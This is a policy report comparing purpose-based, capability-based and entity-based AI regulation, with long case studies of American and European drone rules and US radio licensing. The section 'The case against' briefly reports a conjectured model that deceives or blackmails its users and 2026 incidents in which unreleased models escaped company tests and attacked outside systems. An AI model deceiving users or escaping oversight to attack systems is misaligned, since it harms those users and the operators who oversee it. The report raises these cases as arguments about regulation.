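# Regulating AI by purpose of use rather than by capability

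## What it means to regulate AI by purpose

Regulating AI by purpose means making a person's legal duties depend on whether they use an AI system as a hobby, for research or for business. The usual alternatives base those duties on what the system can do or on the size of the company that built it. Laws in other fields have long taken purpose into account. The rules for people who fly drones for fun, radio amateurs and chemists who handle toxic agents depend at least partly on why they do these things. The European Union's AI Act also exempts some research and personal use from its duties. People still disagree about whether governments should rely on purpose more generally when they regulate AI.

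Three users might run the same AI model for different purposes. A hobbyist uses it on a gaming computer at home to write stories, a university group studies how it makes mistakes, and a company sells access to it through a website. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a model, in the narrow sense, consists only of its trained parameters and architecture. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and the architecture is the plan for combining them. A system is the wider product, with its interface, data connections and guardrails. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of American state bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, draws the same distinction. The model in this example is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them. All three users have the same file, but only the company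 has built much of a system around it.

Under a purpose-based rule, the company might have to test its service and report accidents, while the hobbyist might have no duties. The university group might fall under a research exemption, which frees research from some or all of a law's duties.

A capability-based rule treats the three alike because its duties depend on what the model can do. Legislators rarely measure capability directly. Most use training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they do so because compute closely tracks capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy for regulators to define, measure and verify. In practice, these rules bind developers more than users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility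 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and an earlier American one of 10^26 specify what developers must do but largely leave open who downstream may obtain the capability.

An entity-based rule attaches duties to the developer based on factors such as its revenue or research spending. None of the three users would notice such a rule unless the company was itself a very large developer.

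Changing one fact at a time makes the difference clearer. If the hobbyist starts charging friends five dollars a month, her duties change only under the purpose-based rule. If all three switch to a much stronger model, only a capability-based rule could treat them differently from before. If a company that spends billions on training its own models buys the small company, the entity-based rule starts to apply, even though the service and its weights haven't changed. Many real laws mix these triggers. A hybrid rule gives lighter treatment to a purpose only within limits on quantity, power, place or scale. For example, radio amateurs may transmit only on certain bands and up to a certain power.

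### Two meanings of "purpose"

The debate conflates the operator's reason for running a system (hobby, research or business) with the field of application, such as hiring, medicine or policing. A professor might run a chatbot for research, while a shopkeeper runs the same one for business. A hospital that uses the chatbot to sort patients and a retailer that uses it to answer complaints both run it for business, but in different fields.

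Most people who say "regulate the use, not the technology" have the field in mind. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to plan against catastrophic harm. He asked legislators to regulate AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, excerpted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed*, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These criteria all describe the field. Most state legislation also focuses on the field, since roughly three-quarters of the bills in the International Center for Law & Economics survey govern what people do with AI systems rather than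 how models are designed. In EU product law, "intended purpose" means the use that a provider specifies in its instructions and marketing, which is also closer to the field than to the operator's reason.

Regulating by field of use and regulating by the operator's reason can give opposite results. A hobbyist who builds a symptom checker for her relatives is working in medicine but not running a business. A company that sells a chess tutor is running a business, but in a field where mistakes do little harm. A rule based on field would cover the symptom checker but not the chess tutor, while a rule based on commercial purpose would cover only the chess tutor.

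An argument for one kind of rule may therefore not support the other. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares experienced drivers taking large Ford pickups through a narrow street at 10 miles an hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are clearly more dangerous, so horsepower is a poor guide to risk. But the driver's reason for being on the road is no guide either. The speed limit is the same for a commuter, a courier and someone out for pleasure, and the teenagers are dangerous because of how they drive. The comparison supports rules about the manner and setting of use, but not more lenient rules for hobbyists or researchers.

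The rest of this report deals mainly with the operator's reason for using AI, and discusses the field of application where a statute mixes the two. The general arguments about use still matter because people who want research or hobby projects left unregulated tend to borrow them.

### The case for regulating use

Advocates of use-based rules want the law to act when someone uses a model, because that is when harms such as fraud or a wrong diagnosis occur. Weights stored on a disk don't injure anyone. They add that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, observes that the ability to write phishing emails can also produce honest marketing copy, and that detailed knowledge of virology could speed the development of a vaccine or a weapon "depending on who is using it and why". Restricting the harmful use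 can, at least in principle, leave the beneficial one available, while restricting the model removes both.

Howard also argues that a model is general-purpose software, like a word processor or a web browser, and that its maker cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. If the law holds the maker liable anyway, he says, only large companies with well-funded legal teams will dare to make such tools, and researchers will avoid promising work for fear of triggering the rules. Howard runs an AI research lab and publishes widely used open-source software, so he was also describing his own position. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* makes the same point by comparing AI to a hammer. The law punishes whoever hits someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on development.

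Copying makes it even harder to control AI at the source. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file for almost nothing and run it where the developer can't see it. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the provider of an open-weight model cannot control what other people do with it. Its example is the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews, which applies to the people who post or sell them and not to the makers of models.

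Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist who has co-founded several data and AI companies, makes a different argument in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He holds that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting a general system will encounter, including tools that do not yet exist. Everyone is capable of crime, he writes, but the law punishes people only after they commit one. His analogy proves less than the title suggests, because a surgeon needs a licence before her first operation, whatever her intentions. Stoica accepts that medicine, driving and running critical infrastructure, his examples of well-governed human activity, need baseline qualifications as well as penalties for harm.

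### The case against

Some harm arises before any use that a regulator could name. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a tendency to deceive would arise while a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is being trained, and that the eventual user could neither detect it nor do much about it. A duty on users makes little sense as a remedy if the system blackmails them. A rule about use also wouldn't reach a developer that guards its research secrets badly and lets a foreign government steal them.

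Much of this was conjecture in 2025, but incidents in summer 2026 confirmed part of it. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes AI models that broke out of company tests and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developers had not released the models, and no customer had used them. These incidents are awkward for purpose-based rules because nobody had lied about the purpose. The companies were doing research and testing, which a research exemption would free from oversight.

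Three weeks later, with similar incidents in mind, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They argue that because no one can firmly guarantee the technology will behave well, governments and companies should put guardrails around its use and its consequences. MacCarthy and Beier accept that premise but conclude that the law must regulate development. Part of the disagreement depends on whether running a model in a test counts as "use". A rule about use could cover the summer's experiments only if testing counts and the rule has no exemption for research.

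Purpose is also easy to misstate. According to the DeepLearning.AI commentary, a model probably could not tell an honest customer who wants help with a product review from a spammer who types the same request. The commentary uses this to argue against regulating model makers, but it counts equally against any rule that depends on knowing why someone runs a model. An inspector examining the computers of the hobbyist, the university group and the company might find the same weights and much the same prompts. The evidence of purpose is in contracts, invoices, grant applications and emails, some of which a dishonest operator writes herself.

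A model's purpose can change quickly, even when the model itself does not. A research group can license its work to a company and be part of a commercial product within days. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets without ever releasing it. They count this as a risk that a use-based rule could partly address, but the rule would help only if someone outside the company knew about the use.

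Rules on use may not be the lighter option either. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Their complaint concerns a broadly drafted rule organised by field, and an exemption for hobbyists would impose little burden by comparison.

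A law's stated target can also differ from what it regulates in practice. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that a statute against AI fraud would in effect regulate models if it made developers share liability for every fraud, because they would have to redesign their models to protect themselves. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) urged California to regulate systems instead of models, but Howard then learned that the drafters of SB 1047 had meant to do so from the start and had made an error in a definition.

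Much of the appeal of regulating AI by purpose is that the alternatives are weak. Rules based on training compute miss small models that reason for a long time before answering, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. Entity-based rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), work poorly for open-weight models and for development scattered among many small contributors. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that risk management matters as much in the industries that apply AI as it does at the frontier. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a hobbyist or a researcher in one of those industries should get lighter treatment.

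### Questions for each case

The general arguments do not settle whether to regulate AI by purpose or by capability, but regulators have decades of experience with this choice in other technologies. That experience can be applied to AI through six questions that can be asked about a drone, a transmitter, a virus or an AI model.

1. Who declares the purpose? It may be the operator, the seller, a funder or an official who grants a permit. A declaration by the person who benefits from it is worth the least.
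2. Who can check it? Curl and Rozenshtein ask of any AI rule whether an outsider can observe compliance, which agency would enforce it, and whether the penalty would deter anyone. An inspector can see whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. For what goes on inside a company, enforcement depends on audits, investigations and whistleblowers.
3. What happens when the purpose changes? A law may require a fresh permit, or attach new duties from the first sale. It may also be silent, in which case the old exemption can outlive its reason.
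4. What evasion has anyone seen? Outright lying is the simple case. Avoision, conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its intent, is harder to punish, because the operator's paperwork is in order.
5. What does the rule cost honest researchers and hobbyists? An exemption can be expensive if claiming it takes a lawyer and six months. The chilling effect that Howard feared from SB 1047 could come just as well from a vague definition of research.
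6. Does purpose predict harm? The law relies on proxies all the time, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede before they criticise training compute as a poor one, and purpose could be a respectable one. A business usually reaches more people than a hobbyist does, has a motive to cut corners and can better afford to comply. Those are reasons to expect more harm from commercial use where harm grows with the number of customers. They say nothing about a model that can do great damage in a single run, since the damage would be the same from a spare bedroom or a university laboratory.

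## Drones: an American hobby exception and Europe's rule without one

In the United States, a pilot who flies a small drone over her street for fun has different legal duties from one who flies the same drone there to photograph a house for sale. In the European Union, their duties are the same. The danger to people below doesn't depend on the reason for the flight, so drones allow a fairly direct comparison between a rule that uses purpose and one that ignores it.

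### From a ban on regulation to a narrow exception

In 2012 the US Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The ban, section 336 of that year's aviation act, had five conditions, which *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft* (Tidgren, 2017) quotes in full. The owner had to fly strictly for hobby or recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation and give way to crewed aircraft. Anyone flying within five miles of an airport had to notify it first, and most aircraft could weigh no more than 55 pounds. Section 336 was therefore a hybrid rule, since a hobbyist who broke any of the other four conditions lost its protection.

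Three years later the FAA required the owners of all drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds, including hobbyists, to register them. Registration cost $5, and the penalties for not registering went up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists registered, according to *That Won't Fly*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye. John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast from the Washington area, sued over the requirement.

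Taylor won in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), when a federal appeals court held that Congress had banned all rules about model aircraft and that the registration requirement was such a rule. The judges wrote that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." The FAA had argued that registration served the act's broader goal of safer aviation, but the court answered that only Congress could change the ban. Congress restored registration later that year.

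Taylor also challenged Part 107, the general rule for small drones that the FAA issued in 2016, and this time he lost. Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, explained that hobbyists remained outside Part 107 only if they met all five conditions, so flying for fun was not enough by itself.

In *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, a 2018 commentary, the law firm Wiley wrote that Congress had meant section 336 for a fairly small community that had built and flown model planes for decades. Many new recreational drone users assumed it covered them too, even though they didn't follow the procedures of the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the organisation Congress had in mind.

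Section 336 also hindered remote identification, or Remote ID. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identity and position by radio, along with the position of its controller or take-off point. This is of limited use if most hobby drones don't broadcast, because a police officer who sees an unidentified drone can't tell whether it is a harmless exempt one. Wiley concluded that the exemption no longer worked for any large category of drones.

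In October 2018, Congress repealed section 336 and replaced it with section 44809 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*. The FAA may now apply general drone rules to hobbyists, including registration and Remote ID. Hobbyists who meet eight conditions may still fly without a pilot certificate or other specific permission from the FAA. They must fly strictly for recreation, follow a community organisation's guidelines, keep the drone in sight and give way to crewed aircraft. They also need authorisation in controlled airspace, which is mostly near airports, and elsewhere must normally stay within 400 feet of the ground. They must pass a basic safety test and comply with the registration rules.

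Hobby status once exempted drone pilots from almost all regulation, but now it mainly excuses them from a harder exam. Congress made that change within seven years, after cheap drones had attracted far more people than the original exemption was designed for. The exemption had worked tolerably for a group with clubs, shared habits and a rulebook, but it worked badly once anyone with a few hundred dollars could claim to belong.

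### How the FAA decides what counts as recreation

The FAA's circular *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (June 2025) sets out the agency's current test, which classifies each flight rather than the pilot or the drone. A recreational flight may not earn any compensation, "monetary or otherwise", or be related to a business. A pilot also can't combine recreation and commerce in one flight, so a wedding photographer who flies for fun in the last five minutes of a paid job is on a commercial flight throughout. The circular is guidance without legal force of its own. On the purpose of a flight, the statute requires only that the pilot fly "strictly for recreational purposes".

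A drone flight can be non-recreational even if the pilot is unpaid, according to *Recreational Flyers & Community-Based Organizations*, the FAA's advice to the public. A parent who photographs a high school football game for the school's website isn't flying recreationally, and neither is a volunteer who surveys a coastline for a charity. The FAA tells pilots who are unsure to assume that Part 107 applies.

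University research, however, counts as recreation. Congress wrote this into a statutory note that covers teaching, academic work approved by the institution and federally sponsored research. A professor who maps coastal erosion on a federal grant can therefore be a recreational flyer, but the charity's volunteer cannot, even if both take the same pictures of the same beach. Congress apparently wanted universities to have lighter rules, so it put their flights in the category that already had them. This is practical, but "recreational purpose" no longer describes why the pilot is flying.

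Unlike the ordinary hobby exception, this arrangement requires a university to approve the work, so an inspector could consult the university's records. University pilots must also follow the guidelines of a recognised community organisation and meet the other conditions. The exemption puts little burden on researchers, who are still subject to limits on height and airspace.

For everyone else, there is little evidence of purpose. The FAA says that recreational flyers should be able to tell an inspector whose safety guidelines they are following. Their answer tests whether they know the rules, but it doesn't show why they are flying. Remote ID gives the location of the drone and of its pilot or takeoff point, but not the purpose of the flight, such as taking pictures that an estate agent has asked for.

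Purpose can also change after landing. Suppose a hobbyist films a lake for her own pleasure and posts the video on a YouTube channel that later begins to earn advertising money. The flight looks commercial if she had already planned to build a business around the channel, but recreational if the idea came to her a month later, even though the flight and the film are identical. The circular provides for case-by-case judgment and has no specific rule for footage whose use changes, so an inspector would have to work out what she intended when she took off.

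### One drone, two flights

The DJI Mini 4 Pro weighs 249 grams, just under the weight at which the United States requires hobby drones to be registered. On Saturday its owner flies it over her neighbourhood for fun. On Sunday she flies the same path to take photographs for a friend's property listing. The second flight is commercial even if she does it as a favour, because the pictures help to sell a property.

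| | Saturday, for fun | Sunday, for the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's qualification | Free online safety test, with proof of passing | FAA remote pilot certificate |
| Registration | None at this weight | Yes, at any weight |
| Remote ID | None, because the drone needs no registration | Yes, except in areas the FAA has approved |
| Operating rules | The statute's conditions and a community organisation's guidelines | Part 107 |
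| Keeping the drone in sight | Yes | Yes |
| Normal height limit | 400 feet above the ground | 400 feet above the ground, with an allowance near tall structures |
| Controlled airspace | Prior authorisation | Prior authorisation |

The American rules for hobby and commercial flights differ mostly in how much the pilot must know and how easily the authorities can trace her. The limits that keep drones away from aircraft are nearly the same for both. Commercial pilots have some extra freedom because they can apply for waivers to fly in ways that Part 107 otherwise prohibits.

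An extra exam for professionals makes some sense if they fly more often or take on harder jobs. It is harder to see why traceability should depend on purpose. If a drone falls on a parked car, the car's owner will want to find the pilot just as much whether the flight was recreational or paid.

### Europe sorts flights by risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) has applied in EU countries since 31 December 2020. It makes no distinction between leisure and business flights. *Rules & Standards*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that the rules consider the drone's weight and specifications and the operation the pilot plans. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts purely personal use.

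Low-risk flights fall into the "open" category and need no prior permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, remain in sight and stay within 120 metres of the ground. Manufacturers give new drones a class label from 0 to 6, broadly from lighter to heavier models (EASA, *What is covered by the regulations?*, 2020). The label helps determine how close to people a pilot may fly. Owners can also fly home-built drones and older models without a label, under separate limits.

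If a flight is too risky for those limits, for example because the drone will go out of sight, it normally belongs in the "specific" category. The operator must assess the risk and show how she will reduce it, and the national aviation authority then decides whether to authorise the flight. For some common operations, the Commission has defined a standard scenario with set precautions, and the operator can instead file a declaration that she will follow it.

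The "certified" category covers the highest risks, such as carrying passengers. Its rules resemble those for ordinary aviation. Authorities certify the aircraft and the operator, and license the remote pilot if there is one.

Registration follows a similar logic. In the open category, operators must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, could strike a person with more than 80 joules of energy, or carries a sensor that can capture personal data. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. At its top speed of about 16 metres a second, the 249-gram Mini has roughly 32 joules, well below the 80-joule threshold. A DJI Mavic 3, at 895 grams and 21 metres a second, has nearly 200.

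In Europe, the owner of the Mini still has to register because it has a camera and isn't a toy, and this applies to both the Saturday and Sunday flights. The drone is light enough that she doesn't have to take an exam for either flight and only needs to know the manufacturer's instructions. European rules require more of her than American rules do when she flies as a hobbyist, but less when she flies as a property photographer.

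Purpose still has a small role, since the exemption for toys depends on whether the maker designed the product for children to play with. Inspectors can verify the maker's intended purpose more easily than a pilot's motives because they can examine the product's design, packaging and marketing before anyone flies.

Model aircraft clubs also kept special treatment. The Commission wrote that clubs and associations had shown a good level of safety and should be able to carry on as before, so national authorities can authorise a club to operate under its own procedures. The open category also includes class C4, for the comparatively simple aircraft that model flyers often use, so that these aircraft don't face disproportionate technical requirements. A lone hobbyist doesn't qualify for the club arrangement just because she flies for fun. The arrangement is based on the club's record and organisation,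 much as section 336 was in principle.

Europe could drop purpose from its drone rules because anyone can weigh a drone and an engineer can test its speed. Those rules show that a capability-based rule can work where capability is easy to measure. The same approach may not work as well for AI, because training compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do.

### What the flight data can show

If purpose predicted danger well, hobby and business flights should differ in how often they break the rules or come close to aircraft. American researchers have collected a good deal of data on drone traffic, but very little of it shows whether the two differ.

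The main study is ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), which Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University led. ASSURE is a university research alliance that works for the FAA. The team recorded Remote ID signals for about a year with seven receivers in five places, four in Indiana and one in Daytona Beach, Florida. AIN's *FAA Study Led by Embry-Riddle Warns of Drone Flights above 400 Feet* (2025) reports that the data included altitudes for 6,037 flights. More than a fifth of these exceeded the usual 400-foot ceiling, with 573 reaching between 400 and 500 feet and 781 going higher.

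Fewer than a fifth of the flights may have been illegal, because some pilots may have had waivers or other authorisation, and the researchers couldn't identify those flights. The altitudes are also imprecise, because the FAA requires a drone's broadcast altitude to be accurate only to within 150 feet and the team assumed that every pilot had launched from the ground. Many of the 573 flights could have been below the ceiling, though measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the flights far above 500 feet.

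According to AIN, the researchers thought the flights above 500 feet were probably recreational, judging by the types of drone. This is the closest the study comes to linking purpose with risk, but the link is weak because estate agents can also buy the small DJI drones that are popular with hobbyists. The team acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether a given pilot was flying under the recreational exception, Part 107 or another authority.

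Recreational and non-recreational pilots use overlapping equipment, according to the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*. Pilots who had made at least one non-recreational flight under Part 107 operated an average of 0.6 drones weighing less than 0.55 pounds and 1.6 weighing between 0.55 and 5 pounds. Recreational flyers who mostly flew outside special identification areas averaged about 0.8 and 1.0, respectively. The Part 107 pilots tended to use somewhat heavier drones, but both groups mostly flew small ones.

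Receivers also miss any drone that doesn't broadcast. In April 2025 about half of Part 107 registrations included Remote ID equipment, compared with 31% of recreational ones. The lightest hobby drones are not legally required to be registered or to broadcast. A sample of Remote ID signals may therefore underrepresent hobby flights, and perhaps careless ones.

An earlier Embry-Riddle study examined whether drone pilots had permission to fly. The FAA had introduced LAANC, an automated system that lets pilots request access to controlled airspace, and predicted that it would cut non-compliant flights by at least 30% within six months. General Aviation News (2020) reported that only 19 of 271 detected flights, or 7%, had approval for their time and place, which hobbyists and professionals both needed. About a third exceeded the legal altitude, and three went above 1,500 feet. The sample is small,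 but 7% is so low that ignorance of the rules or indifference to them must have been common.

The first-year findings of the later project were more reassuring. ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis (A50_A11L.UAS.91)* reported that most flights complied with Part 107, based on data from 166 sensors in 64 areas. The sensors detected only DJI drones. The results needn't conflict, because most drone flights are low, short and uneventful, and compliance can still be poor in the fewer places where permission matters.

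Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports the first annual results of a follow-up project, in which 5.3% of operations took place above 500 feet. The earlier share was about 13% of flights, but the samples differ, so the drop doesn't prove that pilots have improved. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic (A83_A11L.UAS.122)*, the project's own summary, describes most activity as low, slow and close to the operator, typically over thinly populated areas.

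The more worrying figure is that 58% of operations were above the limits on the FAA's facility maps. These maps divide the airspace around airports into squares and show the maximum height at which the FAA can approve a flight without further safety analysis. Only 39% of all operations took place inside mapped areas, so the 58% must be a share of those operations, which is how DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reads it. That would be roughly 23% of all operations, and some of those flights might have had special approval.

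The follow-up does contain one comparison by purpose. Between January and November 2025, Part 107 pilots obtained 73% of the LAANC authorisations in the data and recreational flyers 27%. Yet the FAA estimated from its survey that recreational flyers made about 21.7 million flights in 2024, against 16.6 million by Part 107 pilots who flew for non-recreational reasons. Hobbyists made more than half of the flights but obtained about a quarter of the permissions. They may ask for permission less often when they need it, or they may fly more in parks and fields where they don't need it. The figures also come from different years, and only 24% of the people invited to the survey responded. The comparison is therefore a reason to suspect that hobbyists comply less, but it doesn't measure their compliance.

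Near misses seem to be rare. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) describes a study of nearly 460,000 drone flights around Dallas-Fort Worth airport over three years. Drones came within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft 24 times, or about once every 19,000 flights. Most of these close calls happened within a mile and a half of a runway approach. Location clearly matters, which favours the European method of sorting flights by where and how they happen.

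### Declared purpose and actual purpose

The FAA keeps separate registers for recreational and Part 107 flyers, so owners declare a purpose when they sign up. In the 2024 survey, 36% of respondents from the Part 107 register had flown only for recreation that year. They had accepted stricter rules than their flying required, perhaps because they hoped to find paid work or had followed the advice to assume Part 107 when in doubt. Anyone relying on the register alone would have counted them all as professionals.

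The reverse error would matter more, but the survey couldn't detect it because the FAA asked people on the recreational register only about their recreational flights. A wedding photographer who had registered as a hobbyist to avoid the exam would not have been asked about paid flights. The number of people who misuse the exception is therefore unknown, and the FAA would struggle to estimate it from flight data because paid and unpaid flights look the same on a receiver.

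The survey also suggests that "hobbyist" covers two different groups. Often at the request of clubs or schools, the FAA approves areas where people may fly without Remote ID. About 16% of recreational respondents made at least nine-tenths of their flights in these areas, while 77% made fewer than a tenth there. Those who mostly used the areas flew about 104 times a year and operated an average of 2.3 aircraft weighing between 5 and 15 pounds. The others flew 38 times a year and had hardly any aircraft that heavy.

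Club members fly heavier machines, but they do so at known sites and often with an experienced member nearby. Other hobbyists fly light quadcopters and may launch them from a back garden beside a hospital helipad. A rule based on purpose puts both groups in the same category. A rule based on weight alone would make the club members look more dangerous, so Europe also considers where and how the aircraft is flown and has separate provisions for clubs.

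### A collision over Los Angeles

On January 9, 2025, according to federal prosecutors, a man launched a drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it more than a mile and lost sight of it, and it hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft that collects water from lakes or the sea. The crew landed safely, but the drone made a hole in the wing, and the aircraft had to stop work while the fire was still burning. The man later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

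The drone pilot had no client and apparently only wanted to see what had happened. That is about as innocent a purpose as the hobby exception could cover, but it did not make the flight any safer for the firefighters. A certified pilot flying the same path to take pictures for an insurance company would have put them in just as much danger.

The exception didn't cover the flight because the pilot had let the drone out of his sight and flown it into airspace the FAA had closed for firefighting. Under the FAA's circular, a flight that fails any of the statutory conditions loses the exception and falls under the ordinary rules, which also prohibited this flight. The case therefore supports the exception's conditions more than it supports the purpose test. It might also support a harder exam for hobbyists if the pilot didn't know about the closure, but one accident can't show whether an exam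 would have stopped him.

Until early 2025, software in DJI's drones could block flights in many restricted places before take-off, without having to know why the pilot was flying. DJI has since removed this geofencing in the United States. DroneXL argues that geofencing used to prevent the kind of flights that the follow-up study found near airports. It can't have prevented all of them, since the 2020 study recorded many unauthorised flights while geofencing was still in use.

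In August 2026 the FAA still described separate rules for recreational and other small drone flights, with the 250-gram registration threshold applying only to hobbyists. The main disruption for many American users that year came from new restrictions on DJI, a Chinese company that made more than 96% of the drones in the follow-up study. DroneXL reported that months after the restrictions began, farmers had found no workable replacement. The restrictions depend on who made the drone, so a farmer can't avoid them by showing that he only wants to inspect his crops.

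## Radio: amateur, experimental and unlicensed transmitters

A radio transmitter's power and frequency are as easy to measure as a drone's weight and speed, and they largely determine how far its signal carries and whose reception it disrupts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-federal radio use in the United States, could therefore have ignored purpose, as Europe's drone rules do. It did so for low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers, but it made licences for amateurs and experimenters, who may use much more power, depend on why they transmit.

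### Three sets of rules

Part 97 of the FCC's rules covers radio amateurs. An applicant takes an examination in radio theory and regulations, which volunteers administer, and the FCC assigns her a call sign. She may then transmit with up to 1,500 watts at the peaks of her signal, under *47 C.F.R. § 97.313*, though she must use the least power that will do the job. Some bands have much lower limits, such as the 5 watts of radiated power that FindLaw's *Transmitter power standards* gives for 472–479 kHz. Many amateurs use only ordinary 100-watt sets, according to a press report on The SWLing Post, a site for shortwave listeners.

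In return for this power, amateurs give up commercial use of their stations. According to the FCC's summary, the amateur rules forbid messages sent for pay and messages in which the operator has a financial interest, including any sent for her employer. She may tell other amateurs that she has a used radio for sale, but not regularly.

Part 5 covers experimental stations, which may carry out research, product development and market trials. The applicant describes the experiment, and the FCC sets the frequencies, power and location in the licence. No single power limit applies to all of them. Some experimental shortwave stations run as much as 800 kilowatts, according to Radio World's *FCC Reminds Experimental HF Stations to Identify Themselves*. The FCC estimates that the paperwork takes only about 15 hours per application, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Reviews Paperwork Rules for Radio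 Service Filers* (2025). In April 2026 the FCC asked for ideas on how to streamline experimental licences as part of a programme to help American drone makers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (May 2026)*.

Part 15 covers unlicensed devices, including Wi-Fi routers, baby monitors and wireless headphones. It limits their power regardless of the user's purpose. Typical Wi-Fi equipment may feed up to 1 watt to its antenna. In the FM broadcast band, the limit works out to roughly 20 billionths of a watt, enough to play a phone's music through a nearby car radio. An unlicensed device must tolerate interference from licensed stations and stop transmitting if it causes them harmful interference. The maker usually has to get a transmitter certified before selling it, but a hobbyist may build up to five devices for personal use without certification.

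| | Amateur (Part 97) | Experimental (Part 5) | Unlicensed (Part 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Personal interest, training and emergency help, but no business | Research, development and trials, but no commercial service | Any |
| Entry | Examination and licence | Application and licence | Nothing for the user; usually certification for the maker |
| Power | Up to 1,500 watts, less on some bands | Set in each licence | 1 watt for typical Wi-Fi, far less on many other frequencies |
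| Call sign | At least every ten minutes | At least every 30 minutes, unless the FCC grants a waiver | None |
| Messages that hide their meaning | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Allowed | Allowed |

### Listening for purpose

Anyone with a suitable receiver can hear what an amateur is saying, whereas FAA inspectors can't see why a drone is in the air. The amateur rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, forbid "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". They allow Morse code and digital formats that other people can decode. Exceptions to the ban include commands to satellites and model aircraft.

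This openness began partly as an economic restriction. A 2006 Federal Register notice quotes an older treaty that required amateurs in different countries to communicate in plain language. It limited their messages to technical tests and personal remarks too unimportant to justify using the public telecommunications service. Governments apparently wanted to protect the income of telephone and telegraph companies as well as the airwaves. A 2003 conference replaced this wording with the ban on obscuring a message's meaning. The ban also lets other amateurs check that the bands remain free of business.

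The call sign links each conversation to a name in a public database. The United States had about 760,000 amateur licensees in 2023, according to ARRL, their national association, and many of them listen in the evenings. Under an agreement with the FCC, ARRL also trains volunteer monitors, who record suspected violations, write to the operators and refer serious cases to the agency. The monitors benefit from the rule themselves because business traffic would crowd the bands they use.

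Monitors listening in could easily catch a taxi company dispatching its cars on an amateur frequency, but probably not two traders who had agreed beforehand that a remark about the rain meant "sell". A business that needed to send information all day would still leave a pattern, and monitors could trace it by its call sign.

When the FCC punishes people, it usually relies on something easier to prove than motive. In 2022 it proposed a $34,000 fine for an Idaho amateur who had transmitted on a frequency that firefighters were using during a wildfire. He said he had been trying to warn them about hazards, a better motive than that of the drone pilot over Los Angeles, but it made no difference to the offence. *This Week at the FCC*, from the Vermont Association of Broadcasters, reported a $60,000 fine for a pirate broadcaster in Miami Gardens, Florida. The FCC had to show that he was running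 a station without a licence, but didn't have to establish why.

### Citizens' Band and the amateurs' amplifiers

In 1958 the FCC opened Citizens' Band (CB) channels around 27 MHz for short-range personal and business messages. Users needed a licence but no examination, and a CB set could transmit with only about 4 watts. The CB rules of the 1960s were the reverse of the amateur rules, because they allowed business use but forbade people to use CB as a hobby. A plumber could radio his office, but he wasn't supposed to chat with strangers for fun.

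People used CB radio to chat with strangers for fun. After the 1973 oil crisis, truck drivers used it to find fuel and to warn one another about police enforcing the new 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, and millions of motorists joined them. Many never applied for a licence and used nicknames, or "handles", instead of call signs, so a monitor who heard them break the rules could not look up their names.

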